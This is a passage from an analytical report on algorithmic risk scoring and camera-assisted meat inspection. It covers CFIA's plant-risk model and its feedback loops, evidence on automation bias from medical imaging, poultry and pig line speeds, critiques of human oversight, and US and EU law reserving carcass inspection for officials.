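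CFIA had updated the algorithm 13 times since 2019, with advice from outside scientists, but had no written procedure for updates and no central record of them. Two committees that received reports on the model had not formally met since autumn 2024. The model only partly complied with the federal directive on automated decisions. The auditors still concluded that effective governance elements were in place, which was generous given their finding that CFIA could not vouch for the quality of its data.

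The audit did not cover how officials use the scores when they plan inspections, so it could not show how often they disagree with a low score and send an inspector anyway. Overriding a low score this way is the most important form of human oversight here, and it has the same weakness as referral on the slaughter line. Officials have little reason to question a low score when nobody has visited the plant.

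CFIA's Inspector General, Scott Rattray, sent inspectors to 54 plants, focusing on plant-based products. The agency's rules required it to inspect every domestic plant annually, but 26 of the 54 had never had a visit, according to The Globe and Mail's *Federal probe into deadly listeria outbreak finds major flaws with algorithm* (August 2025). About 40% did not comply with food safety rules and had failed to identify *Listeria* as a potential hazard. Three had critical problems; one then had its licence suspended and the other two gave theirs up.

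The 40% figure shows that the gap in Joriki's plan was far from unique, but it is not an estimate for all Canadian food plants, because CFIA's *Statement from the President of the Canadian Food Inspection Agency* calls the 54 plants "a selection".

### What has changed

In March and April 2025, staff added the missing plant identifiers by hand to five years of recall files. CFIA has also made the questionnaire compulsory for plants that apply for, renew or amend a licence. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Canada cracks down on import, domestic food businesses*, from early 2026, reports that the agency has added chemical hazards to the risk calculation and will take more account of complaints. The audit's action plan set a September 2026 deadline for a process to check the quality of plants' answers.

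This last step matters most because a compulsory form supplies missing information, but a manager can still overstate the plant's precautions. Private audits have a similar weakness because the plant pays for them. Joriki said its plant had undergone such audits every year. CFIA calls them a minor factor in the model, and they should probably remain one.

CFIA also set out to inspect more than 2,400 manufactured-food plants by autumn 2026, mainly licensed plants with no inspection on record. If it publishes the share of plants that failed in each risk category, it will have a much better test of the model than any it has used so far.

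CFIA's earlier test compared the scores with the judgement of senior inspectors, who each sorted ten plants by risk. The scores and the inspectors' judgements agreed well for manufactured foods but only moderately for fruit and vegetables. For fish, the disagreements led CFIA to revise its product categories. Inspectors of maple products gave little weight to volume, but CFIA left the formula unchanged because volume reflects how many people are exposed. The inspectors worked from summaries of the same kind of information as the model used, so a false answer about safety measures could have distorted both the scores and the inspectors' judgements. Agreement between them also does not show that high-scoring plants make more people ill.

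### No visit, no violations

Suppose two dairy plants are identical to the auditors' fictional one, and both have two sanitation faults. An inspector happens to visit the first and records the faults, so its score rises to 3.1010 and it moves to category 4. Nobody visits the second. If the model treats its empty record like a clean one, its score stays at 0.3843, about an eighth of the first plant's, though the plants are equally dirty. The next year, inspectors return to the first plant, which may have fixed its faults by then, and skip the second again.

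When a plant's risk score is too high, an inspector visits, finds nothing wrong and records a clean result, which tends to correct the score. But a score that is too low prevents the visit that would correct it. Machine learning would not solve this problem, because software trained on past violations would reflect where inspectors had looked as well as where the faults were.

The questionnaire may create a second feedback loop. Among plants that had not completed it at the start of the year, 21.4% of those inspected went on to complete it, compared with 10.0% of those not inspected. Inspectors probably prompted some plants to respond, although the plants they visited may have been more likely to respond anyway. If inspections prompt responses, an uninspected plant is likely to lack both an inspection record and a description of its safety measures.

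### Why target at all?

Despite these problems, an agency that cannot visit every plant should use what it knows about risk. The US Food and Drug Administration does this at the border, where its PREDICT software scores food shipments by risk and staff physically examine only a small fraction of them. Feedback is easier to collect at the border than from plants. A regular importer sends many shipments and each examination adds a result, while an inspector may see a food plant once a year at most.

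In an invented example, an agency covers 1,000 plants and can make 200 visits a year. Its model gives 200 plants a high risk score, and 30% of them (60) have a serious fault. The other 800 get a low score, and 5% of them (40) have a serious fault. In this example, inspectors always find the fault when they visit.

| How the agency uses its 200 visits | Faults found in high-scored plants | Faults found in low-scored plants | Total |
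|---|---|---|---|
| At random among all plants | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| All to high-scored plants | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 160 to high-scored plants, 40 at random among the rest | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Targeting triples the number of faults found. But if inspectors visit only high-scored plants, the agency will record no violations at the other 800, and officials could easily mistake this for proof that the model works.

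### Random visits and complaints

If the agency reserves 40 visits for randomly chosen low-scored plants, it will find ten fewer plants with serious faults each year, but it will get violation data that do not depend on the score. Suppose the model deteriorated until 20% of low-scored plants had a serious fault. The random visits would then find about eight of them, and the chance of finding two or fewer would be less than 1%, so the agency would probably notice within a year. The sample stays random only if inspectors visit all the plants drawn, including the remote ones.

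Random visits are much worse at protecting the customers of any one plant. Each low-scored plant has a 1 in 20 chance of a visit each year, and about a 60% chance of going ten years without one. A maximum gap between visits would prevent this, but visiting all 800 of these plants at least once every five years would take 160 of the agency's 200 visits a year. A shorter first visit, mainly to check that the hazard plan covers the obvious dangers, might be a workable compromise.

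Complaints can also break the loop, because customers can make them whether or not an inspector has visited. CFIA followed up on the complaints about Joriki, but without a full inspection. Jennifer Ronholm, a food scientist at McGill University, told The Canadian Press that mould, spoilage and *Listeria* all indicate a problem after pasteurisation, and that the complaints justified a closer look at how the plant made its products. CFIA says there is no causal link between mould and *Listeria*. Both can be right, since the same lapse in hygiene could let in either one without one causing the other.

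A complaint about possible contamination should therefore trigger a full inspection if the plant has never had one, whatever its score. This would catch some plants that the model missed, but customers are much better at noticing mould than *Listeria*, so complaints cannot replace random visits.

### The end of daily inspection in some meat plants

On 1 October 2026 the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) stopped daily inspections in meat plants that do not export to the United States. The Canadian Press' *Changes to inspection rules at food plants putting safety at risk* (2026) reported the change in November, based on agency documents. Plants that export to the United States keep daily inspections because of US trade requirements. CFIA says the same safety rules apply to all plants, and that it will set inspection priorities in those without daily inspections by risk, compliance history,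 and regulatory and trade requirements.

The agency describes the change as a "reallocation", with about $30 million redirected and around 250 new inspection and oversight positions. That may be accurate for the agency as a whole, but a plant that no longer gets a daily visit is inspected less than before. CFIA's workforce also fell from 6,833 in 2024 to 6,207 in March 2026, and its *2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) schedules spending cuts of $3.8 million in the current financial year and $70.3 million in the next.

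Milton Dyck, president of the inspectors' union, called the new approach "a black box". The union has jobs to defend, and the description is only partly fair if CFIA relies on its existing model, because CFIA publishes that model's risk factors and lets plants see their own results. Dyck's complaint about the frequency of inspections is more specific and stronger. The old standard was one visit a day, which anyone could understand and check. According to the union, CFIA has not said how often inspectors will now visit domestic plants.

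Fewer visits will also mean fewer recorded violations, even if hygiene stays the same or gets worse, so CFIA should not treat a fall in recorded violations as evidence that the change is safe. Random unannounced visits to the affected plants would be a fairer test. CFIA also publishes the share of higher-risk food recalls that took place before anyone reported harm to the agency, which is harder to improve by inspecting less. That share fell from 92.1% in 2023–24 to 71.9% in 2024–25, the year of the Joriki recall. The current target is at least 84%.

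## Do human checks catch the machine's mistakes?

People can catch a machine's mistakes when they have time to look and nothing to lose by disagreeing. On a fast slaughter line, inspectors have very little time, and an objection can hold up production. Most experiments on people checking AI involve doctors reading scans and X-rays, so they offer only indirect evidence about carcass inspection.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the most encouraging of them, a Swedish trial of breast screening called MASAI. Researchers randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In one, radiologists read the mammograms with AI support. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is the normal practice. The radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading to do. Of all the cancers found at screening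 or before the next one, they caught 80.5% at screening, against 73.8% in the other group. Specificity was the same in both.

Human checking and AI can work well together. But a chicken passes the inspector only once, while a radiologist can look at a mammogram for as long as necessary, and a woman comes back for another examination after a false alarm.

### Following wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people advice that is deliberately wrong. Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, who sorted mammograms into categories of suspicion with suggestions from a supposed AI system. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound operators, reports that the radiologists' accuracy was about 80% when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 19.8% among the inexperienced, 24.8% among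 the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced. Correct suggestions probably raised the 80% figure, so the gap overstates how much the wrong ones reduced accuracy.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment, in which nine readers searched 20 brain scans for bulging arteries, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without AI but only 7 times out of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

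This is a reason to put experienced inspectors beside a new camera, though experience does not fully protect against the machine's mistakes. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were still wrong more than half the time after bad advice. The brain scan study also had only 30 ratings from very experienced readers.

People sometimes judge a case correctly but follow the machine's wrong advice anyway. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw AI estimates that were sometimes wrong, then classified breast images and recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases that trainees had classified correctly, they changed their recommendation to fit the wrong estimate. An inspector could similarly record a harmless local abscess but condemn the whole carcass because the system recommended it, and a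 reviewer would miss the error if the log contained only findings.

Reassurance from an AI is harder to notice than bad advice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees why they had revised their mammogram readings after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the classification, it was often because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

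On a slaughter line, a false alert about faeces leads at worst to some unnecessary trimming, so the more serious danger is that people trust the machine when it gives no alert. Sánchez reports that the accuracy of people reading scans also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer. The earlier example of 10,000 pigs, 200 of them contaminated, gives an idea of how large the effect could be. With the Danish accuracy figures, the camera finds 63 contaminated pigs and the inspector finds 30 of the 137 the camera missed. If inspectors search half as well because the camera is there, they find 15. If they stop searching altogether, they find none, but the camera's 63 is still more than the 44 an inspector would find alone.

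A plant might therefore catch more faecal contamination with the camera than without it, even if its inspectors became completely complacent. But it would catch fewer other defects, such as abscesses and infested wounds, because the camera cannot recognise them and the inspectors would have stopped looking.

People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, and doctors without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. When a machine is clearly better than the person checking it, letting that person overrule it freely can make the results worse.

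### Rare defects and long shifts

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, because they become quicker to decide that nothing is there. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Inspectors condemn about 6 in 10,000 American pigs, or about one every 87 minutes at 1,106 pigs an hour. Condemned pigs are therefore much rarer than the tools in the laboratory experiment. Unlike the volunteers, inspectors are trained, and they also see plenty of minor defects that keep them searching. MASAI shows that professionals with enough time can cope with rare targets, since only about 6 women in 1,000 had a cancer to find. But the laboratory result is a good reason to doubt that an inspector who excels at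 recognising a disease in training will do as well on the line.

Sorting the animals before inspection makes the problem worse. In the American system for fast poultry lines, plant employees remove unacceptable birds before the federal inspector sees the rest. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) argues that the inspector can work more efficiently because the remaining birds are more likely to pass. That is true, but the inspector also sees fewer unacceptable birds. A camera that removed most of the remaining defects would have the same effect, and a better camera would probably make the inspector worse at catching what it missed.

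Attention also fades with time. In a 1948 experiment, Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. Their detection rate fell by 10–15% within the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Watching a monitor for alerts is much closer to this task than traditional inspection is, because a traditional inspector handles or at least examines each carcass. Rotating people between the monitor and other work every half-hour or so would be a simple precaution.

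### Too many alerts

People respond to fewer alarms when more of them are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested this in a 1995 laboratory study, *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*. Volunteers worked on a task while alarms of differing reliability went off, and about 90% of them matched their response rate to the reliability. If a quarter of the alarms were genuine, they answered roughly a quarter.

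In the 10,000-pig example, 23% of the camera's flags are right. An operator who acted on only 23% of the flags, and ignored the rest without looking, would act on about 14 of the 63 correct ones. An operator who checked every flag with the directed second look described earlier would confirm 57. Both operators receive the same flags, so the camera's benefit depends almost entirely on whether the operator checks them.

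Operators are more likely to check a spot on the skin than Bliss's volunteers were to interrupt their main task, because the check takes only a few seconds. These checks are manageable on a pig line with an alert every two minutes. They would be harder to keep up with on a chicken line running at 175 birds a minute, where a system with a false-alarm rate of 2% would raise a false alert every 17 seconds.

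### Does relying on AI wear skills away?

An inspector who has relied on a camera for a year may inspect poorly when it breaks down. The evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel with a small camera and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez cites a Polish study that compared doctors' unassisted performance before and after their clinics introduced AI. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no control group, so something else might have caused the drop.

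*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did not find such a drop. In this Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, with AI, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
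|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The inexperienced doctors did better while they had AI but did not keep the improvement, and the experienced doctors did not benefit from it.

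The trial could have missed a small loss of skill, but probably not one as large as the Polish figures suggest. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.73, where 1 means no change. The Norwegian 95% intervals were 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones, so both narrowly exclude 0.73. However, the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and most of the Norwegian doctors used AI for only about 100 examinations each, whereas a meat inspector could examine 100 pigs in under six minutes.

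Recognising a smear of faeces is also simpler than finding a flat growth in a fold of bowel, and the skill may last longer without practice. Judging whether an infection has spread through a carcass is more like the doctors' work. Plants could protect both skills by having inspectors work without the camera's output for part of each week, which would also show how well they inspect unaided.

### A third of a second per bird

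All these weaknesses get worse when people have less time. In February 2026, FSIS proposed to raise the speed limits for poultry and abolish the limit for pigs in plants where employees sort the animals first. The table shows the time between one animal and the next.

| Line | Animals per hour | Time per animal |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens, current limit (140 a minute) | 8,400 | 0.43 seconds |
| Chickens, proposed limit (175 a minute) | 10,500 | 0.34 seconds |
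| Turkeys, current limit (55 a minute) | 3,300 | 1.1 seconds |
| Turkeys, proposed limit (60 a minute) | 3,600 | 1.0 seconds |
| Pigs, current limit | 1,106 | 3.3 seconds |
| Pigs, fastest plant with a waiver | 1,450 | 2.5 seconds |

When people search a scene, their eyes typically rest on each point for about a quarter of a second. A single inspector on a chicken line therefore gets one good look at each bird at either speed, and at 175 birds a minute has almost no time left to decide anything. The inspector can't realistically compare that look with a camera's result, let alone consider whether the camera might be wrong, but can still notice an obviously bad bird or a run of dirty ones.

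FSIS has already allowed the proposed chicken speed at some plants. After a pilot project, it let 20 plants keep running at up to 175 birds a minute, and in 2018 it began to consider waivers for others. FSIS cites a peer-reviewed study of data from 2018–2019 that found no significant increase in *Salmonella* or in recorded violations at the plants with waivers.

The *Salmonella* results are fairly good evidence that those plants stayed hygienic, because a laboratory test does not depend on what the inspector sees. But FSIS had chosen plants that met its criteria, so other plants may do worse at the same speed. The violation records are weaker evidence because inspectors write them. If inspectors notice less at 175 birds a minute, the number of recorded violations could stay flat while hygiene gets worse. Neither result shows how many visibly diseased birds an inspector misses with 0.34 seconds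 per bird.

### The power to slow the line

Both proposals would let the inspector in charge keep the power to slow the line. FSIS would also make clear that the inspector can use this power when federal staff can no longer examine every carcass properly.

The Meat Institute's *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* defends higher speeds by stressing that inspectors can slow or stop the line in any plant. The trade body also argues that the rules would make meat cheaper and give companies the certainty they need to invest. FSIS estimates that if 58 chicken and turkey plants ran about 15% faster, the net benefit would be $184 million a year, or about $3 million per plant.

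That sum is also a guide to what an order to slow down would cost. In the hospital experiments, a reader who disagreed with the AI delayed nobody. An inspector who slows a chicken line affects everyone in the building and has to justify it to a manager who is losing money. It helps that the inspector does not work for that manager, but the plant employees who sort the birds beforehand do, and they may reasonably worry about the consequences of repeatedly asking for a slower line. Medical studies cannot show how strongly this pressure affects decisions. An inspector also has to notice a problem before ordering a slower line, and problems get harder to notice as the line speeds up.

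Unions have opposed higher line speeds mainly on the grounds that they endanger workers. FSIS first abolished the speed limit for pigs in 2019, and the United Food and Commercial Workers Union sued over the faster lines and a cut in the number of federal inspectors. In March 2021 a federal court in Minnesota struck down the part of the rule on line speeds, holding that FSIS had acted arbitrarily and capriciously by inviting comments on worker safety and then failing to consider them. The rest of the rule stayed in force, and the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour returned that June.

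The ruling concerned how FSIS reached its decision and did not settle whether an inspector can examine a pig properly in less than 3.3 seconds. FSIS now has a study of 574 workers at the six pig plants with waivers, and maintains that it has no legal authority over plant workers' safety in any case.

Neither proposal had become a final rule by mid-2026. A July notice from the National Chicken Council, *OIRA releases 2026 regulatory plan and unified agenda* (2026), reported that FSIS was still working towards a final rule for poultry.

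FSIS reportedly lost 786 staff between January 2025 and June 2026. The figure covers the whole agency, so it does not show how many of them worked on slaughter lines. The law requires federal inspection of every carcass, so a poultry line cannot run without its inspector. Shortages are more likely to affect relief inspectors, who let colleagues rest, or veterinarians, who examine retained carcasses. The visual inspection rule of May 2026 also allows FSIS to assign fewer inspectors to some pig plants.

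### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies themselves do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system, point to the person supervising it, and avoid asking whether it should use the system at all. That person may also be blamed when something goes wrong.

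Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The debate over line speeds follows the pattern that Green describes, though it is not about AI. FSIS and the industry cite inspectors' power to slow the line as a reason the limit is unnecessary, but they do not show how well inspectors can judge when to use that power at the new speed. The same could easily happen with cameras. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Justin Ransom, told processors in February that the agency was exploring AI tools for faster oversight.

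A hospital example supports Green's claim that people who handle individual cases may not notice that a whole system is poor. Sánchez describes a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a test by outside researchers, it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Routine use had not revealed the problem, since doctors can notice an absurd score for one patient but need a study to find out that the scores are poor on average.

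MASAI is one of several replies to Green. It shows that people and AI can do better together than people alone, at least in a task with good images and enough time. Sánchez considers the evidence of benefit in such detection tasks stronger than the evidence of harm, which comes mostly from small or non-randomised studies. MASAI counts against the claim that oversight generally fails, but it supports the proposed remedy because it is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

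Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can be effective if the person has enough power to intervene, a good enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. Federal inspectors on a fast chicken line have the power and, one hopes, the right intentions, but they hardly have time to understand what they are seeing. A veterinarian examining a retained carcass can meet all four conditions.

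*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) notes that a person may be included in an automated process for reasons other than correcting errors, such as to slow it down or to take responsibility for it. This is a fair point, but a consumer would be right to object if an agency described a person included for those reasons as a safeguard against contaminated meat.

Green's argument is strongest where a person must check a machine at the machine's speed, and much weaker for referrals, where the person has minutes and can gather new evidence. An agency that wants to count human checking as a safety measure should therefore have to show how many errors the checkers catch, just as it would for the camera.

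### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

If people form their own view first, the machine has less chance to influence it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, readers judged X-rays before they saw the AI's answer and could then change their minds. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong.

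On those figures, the AI would help the whole group on balance if it was right more than about a quarter of the time, a low threshold. However, the students became 3.4 points less accurate on X-rays that showed disease, even though their overall accuracy improved. Most carcasses are healthy, so a plant that looked only at average accuracy could miss this kind of loss.

All the readers made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, so the experiment shows that judging first does not eliminate automation bias, but it cannot show how much judging first reduces it. Judging first is still a sensible rule for retained carcasses. The veterinarian could record a decision, then see the system's recommendation, and look again if the two differ. The rule makes no sense for alerts meant to direct an operator to a particular spot, and it is impractical on a chicken line, where nobody has time for two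 decisions.

### Planting defects

Airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they catch. Laboratory results give this practice some support. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback, people kept searching well for a while when targets became rare again. Several other attempts to stop people missing rare targets failed.

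A slaughterhouse can easily plant a defect in video review by adding a clip of a known incident to the queue. On the line, it needs a marked carcass or a harmless artificial stain, and someone to remove it if the inspector doesn't. The measured catch rate is imprecise unless the slaughterhouse repeats the test often. If an inspector caught 22 of 100 planted stains, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 30%.

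Planted birds could also be used to test whether people catch fewer defects at higher line speeds, a question the line-speed proposals leave open. A plant with a waiver could run at 140 birds a minute on some days and 175 on others, with the same kinds of planted defect. About 300 planted birds at each speed would probably be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. At 30 planted birds a day, the test would take 20 working days.

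### Checking a sample of what passed

Random re-inspection is the most direct way to find what both the camera and the inspector missed. Authorities already use it for poultry, but its value depends on how common the defect is and how careful the second look is. In the 10,000-pig example, 107 contaminated pigs remain among the 9,634 that neither check flagged. Thoroughly examining 300 of those would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one contaminated pig. If re-inspectors detected only 22% of contaminated pigs, as the first inspector did, the chance would be about even. Re-inspectors therefore need a stationary carcass, good light and a minute or two.

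The method fails for rare diseases. If 3 in every 10,000 passed pigs should have been condemned, a plant would have to re-examine about 10,000 to be 95% sure of finding one. MASAI avoided this difficulty because missed cancers were eventually diagnosed, and the researchers could trace them to the women they had screened. People can rarely trace a stomach illness to one missed carcass.

### Limiting the number of alerts

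Suppose an operator can properly check 180 alerts an hour. On a line of 175 birds a minute with a 2% false-alarm rate, false alerts alone come to 210 an hour. Raising the camera's alert threshold would reduce the operator's workload, but the camera would miss more birds that it should flag. Adding a second operator or slowing the line to 150 birds a minute would solve the problem without increasing the camera's miss rate.

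A limit on alerts should therefore apply to the plant as well as the software. When alerts exceed the limit, the plant should slow the line or add another person, especially since a sudden rise may mean that the birds really are dirtier. The experiments on alarms make such a limit plausible, but they did not test one on a slaughter line, and the figure of 180 is invented. Each plant would have to find its own limit, for example by deliberately introducing defects at different alert rates.

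### Protecting the person who stops the line

American inspectors already have the legal power to slow production. They need assurance that using it in good faith will not count against them if the plant turns out to have been in control. Plant employees need this assurance more, because the plant pays them. A rule against retaliation is worth having even without an experiment to prove its value. But publishing the number of slowdown orders, by plant and line speed, would help show whether people use the power. If a plant with fast lines has no such orders in a year, it may be exceptionally well run, or its inspectors may have given up on issuing them.

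### Tracking whether overrides were right

A high override rate can mean that the system is poor or that its operators are careless, so the rate alone is of little use. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and examining cases where a right answer became a wrong one. This is a proposal, but the X-ray experiment used much the same method to measure automation bias.

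The same review describes a test that shows why image quality should also be recorded. Twenty operators used an AI ultrasound tool on the same five patients. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, and the operators' biopsy decisions were no better with the tool than without it (69.2% against 69.8%). Five patients is a very small sample, but a splashed lens or a badly hung carcass could similarly affect the accuracy of an AI tool that uses camera images.

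A plant would also need to know which overrides were correct. It could hold a random sample of carcasses on which the inspector and the system disagreed, and have them examined by a veterinarian who didn't know either result. It should also include some on which they agreed, because an inspector who always accepts the camera's result will miss its mistakes without ever disagreeing with it.

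## Which decisions does the law reserve for a human official?

A plant could not legally replace its inspectors with a camera, even if the camera outperformed all of them. In the United States, a government inspector must examine every carcass. In the European Union, an official veterinarian must decide whether meat is fit to eat, although officials are allowed to inspect only a sample of some poultry flocks. Newer laws on AI and data protection add little to these rules because they mainly cover decisions about people, and inspectors mostly make decisions about carcasses.

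### Two American rulings on what counts as inspection

The Federal Meat Inspection Act requires "inspectors appointed for that purpose" to carry out a "post-mortem examination and inspection of the carcasses and parts thereof" for all livestock. The Poultry Products Inspection Act has a similar rule for "the carcass of each bird processed".

The *Glickman* case of 2000 depended on the meaning of "inspection", which neither act defines. FSIS wanted to hand the sorting of carcasses to plant employees in stages. They would at first remove only defects they could trim, then carcasses with conditions serious enough for condemnation, and finally they would do all the sorting. The government argued that a federal inspector inspected a carcass by watching an employee examine it.

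Randolph answered that an undefined word keeps its ordinary meaning. For about ninety years, inspection had meant examining the carcass by sight, touch and smell. He reasoned that a commander can observe troops without inspecting them, and that the government's argument would make a baseball umpire a pitcher because he watches others throw. The acts require a federal inspector to make a critical appraisal of the carcass itself.

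FSIS then revised the programme. The inspectors' union challenged it again, and the case returned to the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, as *American Federation of Gov. Employees v. Veneman* (2002). In 11 poultry plants, employees still sorted, washed and trimmed the birds, but a federal inspector at the end of the line now examined each carcass before it went into the chiller. In three pig plants, federal inspectors examined every head, carcass and set of viscera from up to three fixed positions. The union objected that this was still not a close and critical appraisal. The court accepted the programme because federal inspectors would personally examine each carcass leaving the line.

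The court accepted the programme cautiously, as a trial. The union's statement, AFGE's *Court okays pilot food inspection model for now*, quoted the court's warning that a review of permanent rules might end differently. FSIS has since made sorting by employees a permanent option for pigs. A federal court later dismissed a challenge to that system, in a ruling published by animallaw.info.

The trial court in *Veneman* found that Congress never made clear how much inspection the acts require. That ambiguity matters more now than in 2002, because an inspector on the fastest chicken lines has about a third of a second to inspect each bird.

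### What the rulings imply for AI

Neither case concerned AI, so the answers in this table are inferences.

| Arrangement | Likely answer under the two rulings |
|---|---|
| The plant's camera sorts carcasses, then a federal inspector examines each one that remains | Lawful |
| The plant's camera clears carcasses, and federal inspectors check a sample | Unlawful |
| FSIS's own camera points out suspicious spots, and an inspector examines every carcass | Lawful |
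| FSIS's own camera clears carcasses, and an inspector examines only those it flags | Probably unlawful |
| A federal inspector in another building judges every carcass on live video | Uncertain |

A camera run by the plant has much the same legal position as the plant's employees. It can sort carcasses before the federal inspector examines them, as employees did in *Veneman*, but it cannot replace the inspector, which is what employees would have done in *Glickman*. Better accuracy would not change this, because the court did not consider how well the employees sorted.

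Software that FSIS ran itself is a harder case because *Glickman* contrasted federal inspectors with private employees, not with government software. Inspectors have also always used tools, and FSIS could argue that an official who tests the software and sets its threshold has made the critical decision for every carcass in advance.

That argument would probably fail. The acts require inspectors, and the poultry act defines an inspector as an employee or official of the federal or a state government, which software cannot be. In *Glickman*, the court also rejected a similar FSIS programme, which would have treated meat as unadulterated once FSIS had determined that the plant's control systems worked. Approving a camera in advance is likewise a judgement about a system, and nobody would have appraised the carcasses that the camera cleared.

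Remote inspection is the most uncertain case. If an inspector watched every carcass on live video and made every decision, a federal employee would still be appraising each carcass, and the provisions that the court quoted do not specify where that employee must stand. However, the inspector could not touch or smell the carcasses. FSIS's 2026 visual inspection rule makes the loss of touch easier to defend for pigs, but the inspector would still miss abnormal smells. The case for remote inspection would be weaker still if the plant controlled the camera, because the plant would then control what the inspector could see.

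Randolph wrote both opinions and, in the second, borrowed the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a law that bans vehicles from a park. The ban clearly covers cars, but whether it covers a toy car is much less clear. Similarly, the inspection acts clearly prohibit replacing the inspector with somebody outside the government, but it is uncertain whether they allow an inspector to look through a lens.

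Courts would also defer less to FSIS's reading of an unclear law than they once did. The trial court in *Veneman* relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. The D.C. Circuit gave FSIS's view only the weight due to experience and informed judgement, as courts still can. But a court would now have to decide for itself whether watching a screen is inspection. If FSIS wants certainty, it will need Congress to amend the acts.

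The two provisions cover only the examination of carcasses, so they do not stop FSIS from using a model for other decisions, such as which plants to sample for *Salmonella*.

### What FSIS has said about AI

FSIS has not claimed that software could replace its inspectors. Its head, Justin Ransom, told a food automation conference in Atlanta on 30 March 2026 that the agency was evaluating AI, advanced sensing and remote visual inspection. FSIS says these tools can complement "the judgment and expertise of FSIS personnel" rather than replace it. In May, it told small plants that these discussions were "worth watching". The speech does not bind the agency, and both statements are too general to show which tasks it has in mind.

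FSIS has been much more specific about chatbots. Plants must have scientific support for the decisions in their HACCP plans, and some had evidently wondered whether a chatbot's answer would be enough. In guidance from April 2026, FSIS said that a plant may use a chatbot to help find possible support, but must review the actual study or published guideline, evaluate it and keep it on file. The agency warned that AI answers can be wrong, outdated or misleading.

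A plant may read in a chatbot's answer that an acid rinse reduces *Salmonella* on pork. The plant then has to find the research behind the answer and check that the research covers a similar product and the same hazard. It also needs to know how large the reduction was, which conditions produced it (such as the acid's concentration and the contact time) and how staff can monitor them. However confident the answer sounds, the plant has no support for the rinse if it cannot find such research.

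The person who develops a HACCP plan must also have the training that federal regulations require. FSIS states that chatbots and search engines do not meet this requirement, so a plant cannot have a chatbot develop the plan in place of a trained person. A trained employee can presumably still use a chatbot while working on the plan.

### What European officials must do themselves

The main EU law on food inspection is the Official Controls Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/625. Under its definition, software cannot be an official veterinarian. Regulation 2019/624 sets out when the veterinarian may leave work to an official auxiliary, and Regulation 2019/627 describes the inspections. The last column of the table is an inference from these rules.

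| Task | Who must do it | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the slaughterhouse's check of food chain information | Official veterinarian, with limited exceptions | Find missing or unusual entries |
| Examine a live animal that someone has put aside as possibly abnormal | Official veterinarian | Suggest further animals to examine |
| Inspect pig and cattle carcasses | Official veterinarian, or an auxiliary for whom the veterinarian is responsible | Point out possible lesions and dirt |
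| Inspect carcasses after emergency slaughter or where someone suspects a dangerous disease | Official veterinarian | Point out possible lesions and dirt |
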